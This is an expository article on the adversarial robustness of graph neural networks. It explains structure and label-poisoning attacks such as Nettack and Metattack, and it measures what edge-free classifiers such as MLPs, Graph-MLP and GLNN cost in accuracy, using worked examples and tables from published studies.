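# Defending graph neural networks by relying less on the observed edges, and what it costs in accuracy

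## How a graph neural network uses edges and how an attacker exploits them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of items and the links between them, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that exchange payments, or customers who buy the same products. To classify an item, a GNN combines that item's features with those of the items linked to it. This often raises accuracy, but it also lets someone who can create or delete links change the prediction for an item without changing its features. One defence is to build classifiers that depend less on the observed links. Some ignore links at prediction time, some replace the observed graph with another one, and some keep the graph but cap the influence of any single link. All of them risk losing information that made the graph useful, so their accuracy matters as well as their robustness.

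Links are often the easiest part of a graph for an outsider to tamper with. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks* (Ai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraud detection in an online shop. A fraudulent user cannot edit other customers' profiles, but he can buy the products they buy or rate products he wants to promote, and each purchase or rating adds a link to the shop's graph.

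### Graphs, features and labels

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. For a graph with $N$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $N \times N$ table with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. The matrix $X$ holds the node features, one row per node. Some nodes have known labels, and node classification means predicting the labels of the others from $A$, $X$ and the known labels.

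Much of the research on attacks and defences uses three citation graphs, Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation with its direction dropped, and the label is the paper's class. The features are a "bag of words", a record of which vocabulary words the paper's text contains. The sizes below come from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), and the last column is calculated from them.

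| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features per node | Average neighbours per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 4.0 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 2.8 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 4.5 |

These graphs are small and have few edges per node. Accuracies that two papers report "on Cora" may come from different data, because several attack papers use Cora-ML, a different version with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, and sometimes call it Cora. The same papers reduce Citeseer to its largest connected component, which has 2,110 nodes.

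Edges help on these graphs because linked nodes tend to share a label, a property called homophily. A paper on neural networks mostly cites other papers on neural networks, so its neighbours help predict its class.

### The graph convolutional layer

The standard GNN is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling. Each of its layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

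The matrix $H^{(l)}$ contains the node representations entering layer $l$, one row per node. The input to the first layer is the feature matrix, $H^{(0)} = X$. $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from every node to itself, so that each node's update includes its own representation as well as its neighbours'. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde{d}_i$ is the number of edges of node $i$, including the one to itself. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

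For each node $i$, the layer takes a degree-weighted average of the representations of $i$ and its neighbours, where node $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$. It then multiplies the result by $W^{(l)}$ and applies $\sigma$, as an ordinary neural network layer does. Two layers are typical, so a node's prediction usually depends on every node within two steps of it.

Without the averaging, a GCN is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own features alone. The reason to use the edges is that they improve accuracy. With 20 labelled papers per class on Cora, Kipf and Welling measured 81.5% accuracy for the GCN and 55.1% for the MLP.

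### What one added edge can do

Suppose a classifier reduces each node to one number, predicts class "A" if the average over the neighbourhood is positive and class "B" if it is negative. A node scores +0.4 and its two neighbours score +0.6 and +0.2. The mean of the three is +0.4, so the prediction is A. An attacker now adds one edge to a node that scores −2.0. The mean becomes

$$\frac{0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 - 2.0}{4} = -0.2,$$

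and the prediction flips to B. Nothing about the node itself has changed. A classifier that reads only the node's own score still sees +0.4 and still predicts A.

A GCN weights neighbors by degree instead of taking a plain mean, which can make the attack more effective. A new fake account can get more weight than a well-connected one. Once the attacker has added the edge, the target has $\tilde{d} = 4$. A fake account with no other links has $\tilde{d} = 2$ and gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{8}$, about 0.35, while a hub with $\tilde{d} = 100$ gets a weight of 0.05.

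An attacker also needs more edges when the target has more genuine neighbours. If the target had twenty genuine neighbours with an average score of +0.4, one edge to a −2.0 node would only lower the mean to about +0.29, and the attacker would need five such edges to flip the label.

Real models show both effects. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-ran seven attacks under the same conditions, with each experiment targeting 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly. On Cora, changing one edge chosen by Nettack, an attack described below, made an undefended GCN misclassify 29.6% of the targets if the change came after training and 33.5% if it came before. Nodes with many neighbours were far harder to flip, with attacks succeeding on only 5% to 28% of them across four undefended models and three citation graphs. Papers that pick targets without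 considering how many neighbours they have therefore tend to overstate how fragile GNNs are, and this is harder to notice on graphs as sparse as Cora.

### The threat model

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker may do and when. A structure attack adds or deletes edges, and a feature attack changes entries of $X$. In evasion, the attacker changes the graph after training, and the model predicts on the altered graph. In poisoning, the attacker changes the data before the model trains on it.

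Whether poisoning or evasion is more realistic depends on how the classifier operates. In the transductive setting, the nodes to classify are already in the training graph, with their features and edges visible and only their labels missing. In the inductive setting, they appear later. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argue that poisoning is the natural threat in the transductive case because the model is trained on the same graph it makes predictions on, so an attacker who alters that graph also alters the training data. Evasion fits the inductive case better. For example, a fraudster might join a shop's network and start making links after the shop has trained and deployed its model. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, explains that a GNN can handle new nodes because it applies the same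 update rule to every node, so one trained model works on graphs of any size.

A perturbation budget $\Delta$ limits the attacker. For structure attacks on an undirected graph it requires

$$\sum_{u<v} \left|A_{uv} - A'_{uv}\right| \le \Delta,$$

where $A'$ is the altered adjacency matrix, so each added or deleted edge costs one unit. Some papers fix $\Delta$ at a handful of edges per target, some let it grow with the target's degree, and some set it as a share of all the edges in the graph. A robustness figure without its budget means very little.

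A targeted attack tries to change the prediction for one chosen node, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues divide targeted attacks into direct attacks, which alter the target's own edges or features, and influencer attacks, which alter only other nodes and affect the target's prediction through the averaging. In their fraud scenario, the attacker hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for an account he does not control.

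Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model and its weights. A gray-box attacker knows the data and the training labels but not the model, so they train a substitute, called a surrogate, and attack that instead. A black-box attacker knows neither the weights nor the labels. An adaptive attack goes further than a general white-box attack because its designer tailors it to the particular defence under test.

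### Nettack and Metattack

Researchers have tested many defences against two attacks, published in 2018 and 2019. Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, is a targeted attack that trains a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear step, so that it can quickly compute the exact effect of any single change on the target. It tries every permitted change, keeps the one that most favours a wrong class over the right one, and repeats until the budget runs out. To avoid detection, it rejects edge changes that would noticeably shift the graph's degree distribution. With a budget of the target's degree plus two, Nettack reduced the share of Cora-ML targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%. Influencer attacks, made through five neighbours of the target, left 67% correct, and adding random edges to nodes of other classes left 61% correct.

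That budget is large enough for the attacker to give the target more fake neighbours than real ones. This explains why even nodes with more than a hundred neighbours were classified correctly only 5% of the time in the Nettack paper, while such nodes were mostly still classified correctly in the 2026 benchmark, where the attacker had at most five edges. Ngo and colleagues compared evasion attacks on four undefended models and the three citation graphs, with budgets of two to five edges, and Nettack was still the strongest in 36 of the 48 cases.

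*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, a global poisoning attack. Poisoning is difficult because every change to the graph also changes the model that training will produce. Metattack therefore treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter. It trains a surrogate model for 100 steps, computes how each possible edge change would affect the loss after training, makes the most damaging change, and repeats. In the strongest version, the attacker first predicts the missing labels and then maximises the loss on those predictions.

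Changing 5% of the edges of Cora-ML, about 400 edges, raised the GCN's error from 16.6% to 24.5%. On Citeseer, changing the same share made the GCN perform worse than a baseline that ignores the graph. About 80% of the changes on Cora-ML were insertions, and most of those joined nodes of different classes, like the edge in the one-number example. Metattack is still in use, and Ai and colleagues tested their defence against it with perturbation rates of up to 20%.

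### Where edges enter, and four ways to depend on them less

A GNN uses edges during training, when the averages affect every weight update, and again at prediction. The stored weights therefore depend on the training edges, and weights trained on altered edges can do more harm than the altered edges themselves. Zügner and Günnemann used Metattack to change 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, then tested weights trained on one version of the graph with the edges of the other. Weights from the clean graph reached 85% accuracy on the clean graph and 83% on the poisoned one, while weights from the poisoned graph reached only 52% on the clean graph. Deleting the edge list before deployment thus blocks evasion through edges but does not undo earlier poisoning.

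The defences fall into four design families, which differ in where they let the observed edges in.

Edge-free prediction takes no edges as input after training. An MLP trained on features alone uses no edges during training either, so a structure attack cannot affect it, whether it comes before or after training. Other edge-free classifiers use the graph during training to get better weights, so an attacker can still poison them by changing edges before training.

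A second family of methods generates node positions. AN-GCN, for example, learns to generate a node's position in the graph from random noise instead of using the node's edges to determine it at prediction time. Training still depends on the observed graph.

Graph purification corrects or rebuilds the graph before classification. Ai and colleagues cite GCN-Jaccard, which deletes edges that seem malicious because their two nodes share too few features. In the one-number example, such a method might delete the edge to the −2.0 node and restore the mean to +0.4. It might also delete a legitimate edge between two papers that use different words.

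The remaining option is to keep the observed edges but limit how much each can change the prediction. The simplest example is replacing the mean with the median. The four scores +0.4, +0.6, +0.2 and −2.0 have a median of +0.3, so the prediction stays A no matter how extreme the added node's score is. An attacker who adds enough edges can still flip the prediction.

### Attacks through features and labels

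None of the four families by itself stops an attacker who changes features or labels. Reading fewer edges can even make a feature attack more effective. If the attacker in the example adds no edge but changes the node's own score from +0.4 to −0.4, the classifier that reads only this score switches to B. The GNN's prediction stays the same because the mean over the neighbourhood is still about +0.13. Zügner and colleagues raised the possibility that relational data might make a prediction more robust because it rests on several nodes at once. In their tests, structure changes damaged the surrogate more than feature changes did, but the surrogate was a graph model, so the comparison does not carry over to an MLP, whose only input is the features. Purification that relies on feature similarity has a related weakness, since an attacker who controls a node's features can make a false edge look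 plausible. According to *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), most proposed defences address structure, and progress against feature attacks has been limited.

Label flipping corrupts some of the training labels but leaves the graph and the features unchanged. It also works on models that don't use a graph. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes its use against spam filters, where relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate mail noticeably lowers detection. An MLP that ignores edges is therefore still vulnerable, because it learns from the corrupted labels. Node classification is an attractive target because labels are so scarce; the standard Cora split has 140, 20 for each of seven classes. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) cites a result in which a single well-chosen flip cut a GCN's accuracy by over 17% on a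 smaller version of Cora-ML.

Defences against label poisoning exist, but *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) calls them relatively scarce. Proofs of robustness are also hard to scale. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), the exact certification method from 2024 is practical only for two-class problems with 20 to 40 labels. The paper proposes a method for larger graphs with more classes. A classifier that may face label poisoning needs a separate defence against it, however it uses edges.

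## Measuring what the edges are worth before giving them up

An MLP trained on features alone is immune to structure attacks, but it may be much less accurate than a GNN when nobody is attacking. On some graphs the difference is over twenty points, on others it is close to zero, and on a few the MLP is ahead. Anyone choosing a defence can measure it directly:

$$\text{gap} = \text{clean accuracy of the GNN} - \text{clean accuracy of the MLP}.$$

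The GNN and the MLP must train and test on the same nodes with the same features. Both also need tuning, which means trying several settings, such as the number of layers, and keeping those that do best on a validation set of labelled nodes not used for training or testing. If the GNN reaches 88% and the MLP 82%, switching to the MLP lowers accuracy by six points before any attack. Other edge-free classifiers may lose less, since an MLP trained to imitate a GNN can recover part of the lost accuracy.

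### The gap on ten graphs

*Graph Neural Networks with Feature and Structure Aware Random Walk* (Zhuo, Yu and Tan, 2021) reported accuracies for an MLP and many GNNs on ten graphs. The table below includes GraphSAGE, a GNN with separate weights for a node's own representation and the mean of its neighbours' representations. The homophily column gives the share of edges that join nodes of the same class.

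| Graph | Homophily | Training labels | MLP | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor CS | 0.81 | 20 per class | 83.0 | 91.3 | 90.2 |
| Cora-ML | 0.79 | 20 per class | 77.1 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 20 per class | 65.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 |
| Deezer | 0.53 | 50% of nodes | 66.6 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| Cornell | 0.30 | 48% of nodes | 81.9 | 61.9 | 80.1 |
| Chameleon | 0.23 | 48% of nodes | 46.2 | 68.0 | 58.7 |
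| Squirrel | 0.22 | 48% of nodes | 31.7 | 52.4 | 41.6 |
| Actor | 0.22 | 48% of nodes | 35.8 | 30.3 | 34.2 |
| Wisconsin | 0.21 | 48% of nodes | 85.3 | 53.1 | 85.1 |
| Texas | 0.11 | 48% of nodes | 81.9 | 61.1 | 83.9 |

The GCN leads by 8.3 points on Coauthor CS, a graph of researchers who have published together, and trails by 20.8 on Texas, a graph of linked web pages. The table cannot separate the effect of homophily from that of the number of training labels, because the graphs with high homophily had few labels and the others had many. Texas also has only 183 nodes, with about 37 in each test, so one page changes the accuracy on a test by 2.7 points. The GCN's accuracy on Texas rose from 52.0% to 61.1% when the model kept the direction of the links.

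On Texas, GraphSAGE does about as well as the MLP. A GCN has to blend a node's features with its neighbours', whereas GraphSAGE can learn to give the neighbours little weight. The GCN's 20.8-point shortfall therefore comes mostly from forced averaging, and doesn't show that using edges is harmful in itself.

Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs of Wikipedia pages, look like the opposite case, since the GCN is over 20 points ahead even though few edges join pages of the same class. Part of that lead may be an artefact, because the original splits for both graphs have overlapping nodes in training and testing, as Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) point out in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*. They used a filtered version of Chameleon with 890 nodes instead of 2,277, on which the previously reported accuracy of a GCN is 41.3%.

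### A two-class example

A small calculation shows why averaging over neighbours helps and how quickly false edges cancel the benefit. Suppose there are two equally likely classes and each node has one feature. The feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its mean is +0.5 in class A and −0.5 in class B. A classifier that ignores edges does best by predicting A whenever the feature is positive. For a node in class A, this is correct with probability

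$$\Phi(0.5) = 69.1\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The figure for class B is the same by symmetry.

Now suppose the classifier averages the node's feature with those of four neighbours, each of which shares the node's class with probability 0.9. If $k$ of the four share its class, the five features of a class-A node and its neighbours have an expected sum of $0.5\,(1 + k - (4-k)) = 0.5\,(2k-3)$. The sum has standard deviation $\sqrt{5}$, so the prediction is correct with probability $\Phi\big(0.5(2k-3)/\sqrt{5}\big)$.

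| Same-class neighbours $k$ | Probability of $k$ | Accuracy given $k$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.61% | 86.8% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 29.16% | 74.9% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 4.86% | 58.8% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 0.36% | 41.2% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.01% | 25.1% | 0.0% |

The contributions add up to 81.8%, so the edges are worth 12.7 points.

An attacker now links the node to $m$ nodes of the other class. Each one subtracts 0.5 from the expected sum and adds one more unit of variance, which gives

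$$\text{accuracy}(m) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{4}{k}\, 0.9^{k}\, 0.1^{4-k}\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5\,(2k-3-m)}{\sqrt{5+m}}\right).$$

| Added opposite-class neighbours | Accuracy with edges | Accuracy without edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 73.8% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 69.1% |

The averaging classifier still does better on a node after an attacker adds one edge to it, but from the second added edge on, ignoring the edges is better for that node. Whether ignoring them is better overall depends on how many nodes the attacker can reach.

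The example assumes that every node has exactly four genuine neighbours, that their classes are independent, and that features are independent once the classes are known. It also uses equal weights, whereas a GCN would weight neighbours by degree, and keeps the decision threshold at zero.

Assuming that the attacker picks nodes of the other class at random also favours the defender. If the attacker instead picks a node whose feature is −2.5, two standard deviations below the class-B mean, a single edge to it lowers the accuracy for a class-A node to 43.3%, which is worse than guessing.

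### Why averaging helps, and when it stops helping

*Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath, 2021) proves a general version of this result. It uses the contextual stochastic block model, a random graph with two classes of nodes in which an edge joins two nodes with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't. Each node's features come from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the node's class.

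In this model, averaging over neighbours pulls the two class means together by a factor of $(p-q)/(p+q)$, because some neighbours are from the wrong class, but it also divides the variance of the features by roughly $D$, the expected number of neighbours. The drop in variance usually matters more when $D$ is large. In the example above, the factor is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The node's own feature does not shrink, so the mean falls only from 0.5 to $(0.5 + 4 \times 0.4)/5 = 0.42$. The standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.46, after allowing for the varying number of same-class neighbours. The ratio of mean to standard deviation therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.91, which explains the extra accuracy.

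Baranwal and colleagues state their theorem in terms of linear separability, meaning that one flat boundary can put every labelled node on the correct side. If the features have standard deviation 1, the class means must be at least about 1 apart without the graph, but only about $1/\sqrt{D}$ apart with it, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $D = 100$ neighbours per node, the classes can therefore be ten times closer together.

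The proof requires $p$ to be clearly larger than $q$ and the number of neighbours to grow faster than the squared logarithm of the number of nodes. For Cora, that square is about 62, but its papers have only four neighbours on average. The theorem therefore helps explain why averaging works on sparse citation graphs, but it doesn't predict how much averaging will help.

A second theorem in the same paper concerns a classifier trained on one graph and tested on another with different edge probabilities $p'$ and $q'$. The classifier still works, but the bound on its loss weakens as $(p'-q')/(p'+q')$ shrinks. Opposite-class edges lower this ratio. Around the attacked node in the example, adding one, two or three of them lowers it from 0.80 to 0.44, 0.20 or 0.03 respectively, based on expected neighbour counts. But the theorem assumes that edges appear at random across the whole graph, so its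 guarantee does not cover a node whose edges an attacker has chosen.

Baranwal and colleagues also note that averaging can reduce accuracy when the graph is noisy and the features are clean. If the class means in the example are changed to +2 and −2, the feature alone gives 97.7% accuracy. Averaging with four neighbours raises this to 98.7% if each shares the node's class with probability 0.9, but lowers it to 88.0% if the probability is 0.7. With the original weak feature, averaging at 0.7 still helps a little, giving 70.6% against 69.1%. The homophily needed for averaging to help therefore depends on the feature, and is about 0.68 for the weak one and about 0.87 for the strong one.

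### Features and labels on a real graph

Real data provide some evidence for the same interaction. In *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help*, Subedi, Kerstetter and colleagues (2025) studied Amazon Computers, a graph of 13,752 products in which 77.7% of edges join products of the same category. They compared a two-layer GCN with logistic regression, a simple classifier that used only the features. They measured macro-F1, which scores each category by its precision and recall and then averages the scores, so that small categories count as much as large ones.

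With 10% of the training labels, the GCN scored 83.5 and logistic regression 77.5. With all the labels, they scored 85.3 and 83.3, so the GCN's lead fell from six points to two. A model that sees only features has little to learn from when labels are scarce, and averaging over neighbours compensates by removing some of the noise.

The researchers then replaced every feature with random noise. Logistic regression fell to 7.9, while the GCN scored 85.9, slightly more than with the real features. The edges alone thus carried enough information for the task, but removing them lowered the score by only two points because the features carried most of the same information. A defender who drops the edges still has the features, so the two-point drop is the relevant figure.

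Averages over classes hide large differences. With 10% of the labels, the GCN raised the score on one product category from 66.1 to 88.9 and lowered it on another from 84.9 to 81.9. Subedi and colleagues conclude that a GCN hurts only classes with low homophily and strong features, which fits the calculation above. The evidence for that pattern is thin, because it rests on two of the ten categories in one graph, and one of the two gained from the GCN when labels were scarcest. The per-class breakdown is more useful as a routine check than as support for this pattern. In fraud detection, for example, a small overall gap could hide a large loss on the fraudulent accounts.

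### Features from language models

Many older measurements use bag-of-words features. Language models turn a text into a vector that captures more of its meaning, which has made the edges less valuable on several graphs.

For *A Comprehensive Analysis on LLM-based Node Classification Algorithms*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs, GCNs and GraphSAGE on the same language-model features, tuned all the models, and repeated each experiment four times. The table shows each GNN's lead over the MLP in percentage points, calculated from their results with features from Mistral-7B, a 2023 language model. "Few labels" means between 0.3% and 10% of nodes, and "many labels" means 60%, or 54% for ogbn-arxiv, a large citation graph. The Computer graph is newer and larger than Amazon Computers.

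| Graph | Homophily | GCN, few labels | GCN, many labels | GraphSAGE, many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 0.85 | +18.9 | +18.1 | +18.8 |
| Cora | 0.83 | +9.4 | +6.5 | +5.6 |
| PubMed | 0.79 | +3.0 | −4.4 | −2.2 |
| Photo | 0.79 | +10.7 | +10.2 | +11.5 |
| Books | 0.78 | +1.1 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| Citeseer | 0.73 | +1.7 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| WikiCS | 0.69 | +1.4 | −2.1 | +1.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.64 | not tested | −0.9 | +0.9 |
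| Instagram | 0.63 | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Reddit | 0.56 | +6.7 | +8.2 | +1.9 |

On Cora with 140 labels, the GCN's lead over the MLP shrinks from the 26 points that Kipf and Welling found to about 9, because the MLP gains about 19 points while the GCN gains about two. Better tuning probably contributed to both gains.

The results on ogbn-arxiv isolate the effect of the features, because only the language model changes. Replacing a 66-million-parameter model with Mistral-7B raised the MLP's accuracy from 68.6% to 75.3% and the GCN's from 73.3% to 74.4%. The GCN went from leading the MLP by 4.7 points to trailing it by 0.9.

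On three of the four graphs where the MLP beats the GCN, GraphSAGE beats the MLP by a point or less. It trails only on PubMed. As on Texas, the GCN does poorly partly because of how it uses the edges. The fair comparison is therefore between the best GNN and the best MLP. On that basis, the edges of WikiCS, ogbn-arxiv and Instagram add about one point when labels are plentiful, which many defenders would readily give up.

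They would be much less willing on Computer, where the MLP trails by at least 18 points however many labels it has. The edges there link products that customers bought or viewed together, and the text is often a user review, which may not reveal the product's exact category. Reddit is also an exception, because the GCN has a substantial lead even though homophily is the lowest in the table. The task is to identify popular users, whom Wu and colleagues describe as high-degree nodes, so a node's number of edges matters as well as its neighbors' labels.

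Newer results also vary by graph. *PromptGNN-sim* (2026) compares the macro-F1 scores of a GCN and BERT, a language model that reads only the node's text. BERT scores higher on PubMed (93.3 against 81.9) but lower on Cora (69.3 against 84.3). On that paper's Photo graph, an MLP beats the GCN by two points, but a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, beats the MLP by fifteen. *When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025) studies systems in which a large language model makes the prediction itself. It finds that the node's own text is often enough, and that passing information between neighbours can give worse results than a plain MLP.

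More labels reduced the GCN's lead on seven of the nine graphs that Wu and colleagues tested both ways, but increased it on Citeseer and Reddit. The best edge-free baseline also depends on the number of labels. RoBERTa, another text-only language model, reached 94.8% on PubMed when fine-tuned on 60% of the nodes, compared with 89.0% for a GCN with bag-of-words features. With only about 60 labelled papers, fine-tuning gave 42.3%, while an MLP on fixed RoBERTa vectors reached 73.2%. Using only the fine-tuned model as the baseline in that setting would overestimate the value of the edges by about 31 points.

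### How tuning and data splits distort the gap

Weak tuning can change a GNN's measured lead over a simple baseline by more than the lead itself. Luo and colleagues tuned the number of layers, the layer width and a few common training options for three standard GNNs. This raised the GCN's accuracy from the 81.6% reported in earlier papers to 85.1% on Cora, and from 89.7% to 94.0% on Amazon Computers. The second gain, 4.3 points, is about twice the GCN's lead over logistic regression that Subedi and colleagues measured on the same graph with all the training labels. The two papers used different splits and metrics, so their numbers can't be combined directly, but a two-point lead is clearly small enough for tuning to change.

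The largest gain was on Roman-Empire, a graph of words in a Wikipedia article that mostly links words of different classes. Tuning raised the GCN's accuracy from 73.7% to 91.3%. Most of this gain came from residual connections, which pass a node's own representation to the next layer through separate weights. Without them, the tuned GCN fell back to 74.8%. GraphSAGE uses a similar mechanism, and the result again shows that a GNN needs to keep a node's own features separate from its neighbours'.

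Comparing a GNN with an MLP understates the value of the edges if only the MLP is tuned, and overstates it if only the GNN is. Luo and colleagues did not test an MLP, so their improved GNN figures cannot simply be compared with an MLP result from an older paper. Wu and colleagues tuned both models but gave the GNNs the extra options of normalisation and residual connections, so their comparison may slightly overstate the value of the edges.

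Measured accuracy also depends on which nodes are used for training and testing. *When Design Rules Break* (2026) cites earlier work that found large differences in accuracy between splits of the standard graphs, and Ngo and colleagues warn that the choice of split can change which model ranks first. Their benchmark runs every model three times on each of the same five random splits and chooses settings by validation accuracy alone.

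The same procedure works for the gap between the MLP and the GNN. Subtracting the two accuracies within each split before averaging helps, because a difficult split tends to lower both. In the Wu experiments on Citeseer with many labels, the GCN led by 2.6 points, but the standard deviations for the two models were 1.2 and 1.8, so the size of the lead is quite uncertain after four runs. The share of labelled nodes should match the intended use, since a gap measured with 60% of nodes labelled is a poor guide to a system that will have 140 labels. If the classifier will have to handle new nodes, training should exclude the test nodes and their edges.

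Node features can also contain edge information that is easy to overlook. For five graphs that lacked ready-made features, Wu and colleagues built some with Node2Vec, which computes a vector for each node from random walks along the edges. They used these features for GNN baselines, and their MLP results above rely on text alone. An MLP given Node2Vec vectors would still depend on the edges, and an attacker could change its inputs by adding edges.

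Another check, from work on classifying whole graphs, where each example is a separate graph, is to rewire the edges at random and retest. If a GNN does equally well on the rewired edges, its accuracy was not coming from the real ones. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) ran this test on GossipCop, a collection of news stories, and accuracy stayed above 90% for the GNNs and for an MLP.

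The other check is to read the gap together with the accuracy. *Graph Label Alignment* (2026) describes a dataset where the best graph model beats the best no-graph baseline by only 1.9 points, but reaches just 26% accuracy. Both models do the task poorly, so the small gap doesn't mean that the features have made the graph redundant. The same caution applies to Actor in the 2021 results, where the MLP beats the GCN but reaches only 35.8% accuracy on five classes.

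## Classifying nodes without edges at prediction time

A defender can drop the edges at prediction time without losing all the accuracy that a GNN gains over an MLP, because the edges can still help during training. A plain MLP never uses the edges, but Graph-MLP uses them in its training loss, and GLNN learns from the outputs of a GNN. NOSMOG also feeds information computed from the edges into the network, which weakens the defence. The main motive for these methods was speed, since a GNN has to fetch a node's neighbours, and their neighbours, before it can classify the node, while an MLP needs only the node's own features.

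### What holds the plain MLP back

An MLP computes $\hat y_v = f_\theta(x_v)$, where $x_v$ is the feature vector of node $v$, $\theta$ denotes the trained weights and $\hat y_v$ contains the predicted class probabilities. It gives two nodes with identical features the same prediction, however different their neighbourhoods are. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Graph-less Neural Networks* that this limit seldom matters in practice, because features such as bags of words have so many possible values. Weights that let an MLP match a GNN can therefore exist, but they are hard to find from a few labels.

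*Classifying Nodes in Graphs without GNNs* (2024) attributes this difficulty to overfitting, in which the MLP fits the few labelled nodes closely and generalises poorly. The designs below use the edges during training to counter overfitting.

### Graph-MLP: edges in the training loss

Hu, You and colleagues (2021), in *Graph-MLP*, train an ordinary MLP with an extra loss term that rewards similar representations for nearby nodes. The second-to-last layer outputs a vector $h_i$ for each node $i$. Training draws random batches of $B$ nodes, and each node in the batch contributes

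$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} \gamma_{ij} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(h_i, h_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(h_i, h_k)/\tau\right)}.$$

The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The weight $\gamma_{ij}$ is an entry of $\hat{A}^r$, the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix raised to the power $r$, with $r$ between 2 and 4. It is positive if node $j$ is within $r$ steps of node $i$ and zero otherwise. The full loss is

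$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \frac{\alpha}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell_i,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the usual classification loss on labelled nodes. With $\alpha = 0$ the model is a plain MLP.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and node $i$ shares a batch with two unrelated nodes and one neighbour, for which $\gamma = 0.5$. If the neighbour has similarity 0.9 to node $i$ and the other two have 0.1, $\ell_i$ is 1.03. If the neighbour and one of the unrelated nodes swap similarities, $\ell_i$ rises to 2.63. Training therefore moves the vectors of neighbours together and those of unrelated nodes apart. An edge that an attacker adds before training has the same effect, so it pulls the target's vector towards nodes of another class.

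With the standard small label sets, the extra term closes most of the gap or all of it:

| Graph | MLP | Graph-MLP | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 57.8 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| Citeseer | 54.7 | 73.1 | 70.3 |
| PubMed | 73.3 | 79.7 | 79.0 |

Graph-MLP's leads over the GCN are uncertain, because Hu and colleagues searched over six settings for Graph-MLP but compared it on Cora with the GCN's original 2016 figure of 81.5%, which later tuning raised to 85.1%. The test nodes were also in the training graph, so the extra term had already used their edges to shape their representations. The results therefore don't show how well the method handles new nodes.

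Hu and colleagues also tested the model with a corrupted graph at prediction time. Graph-MLP's accuracy could not change, because the model does not take the graph as input. The GCN's accuracy fell drastically, even with what they call a tiny disturbance of 1%. Their formula replaces 1% of the entries in the adjacency matrix with random zeros and ones. Nearly all the entries of a sparse graph are zero, so on Cora this adds about 18,300 false edges to a graph with 5,429 real ones. The corruption was random and came after training, so the test does not cover poisoning.

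### GLNN: distillation from a GNN

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In GLNN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, the teacher is a GNN and the student is an MLP. Training has four steps:

1. Train the GNN on the graph, the features and the known labels.
2. Run it on every node of the training graph and store its predicted class probabilities $z_v$, known as soft labels.
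3. Train the MLP to reproduce the soft labels from the features alone.
4. Deploy the MLP without the teacher or the edges.

The student's loss combines a label term and a teacher term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \sum_{v \in V^L} \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(\hat y_v, y_v) + (1-\lambda) \sum_{v \in V} \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}(\hat y_v, z_v).$$

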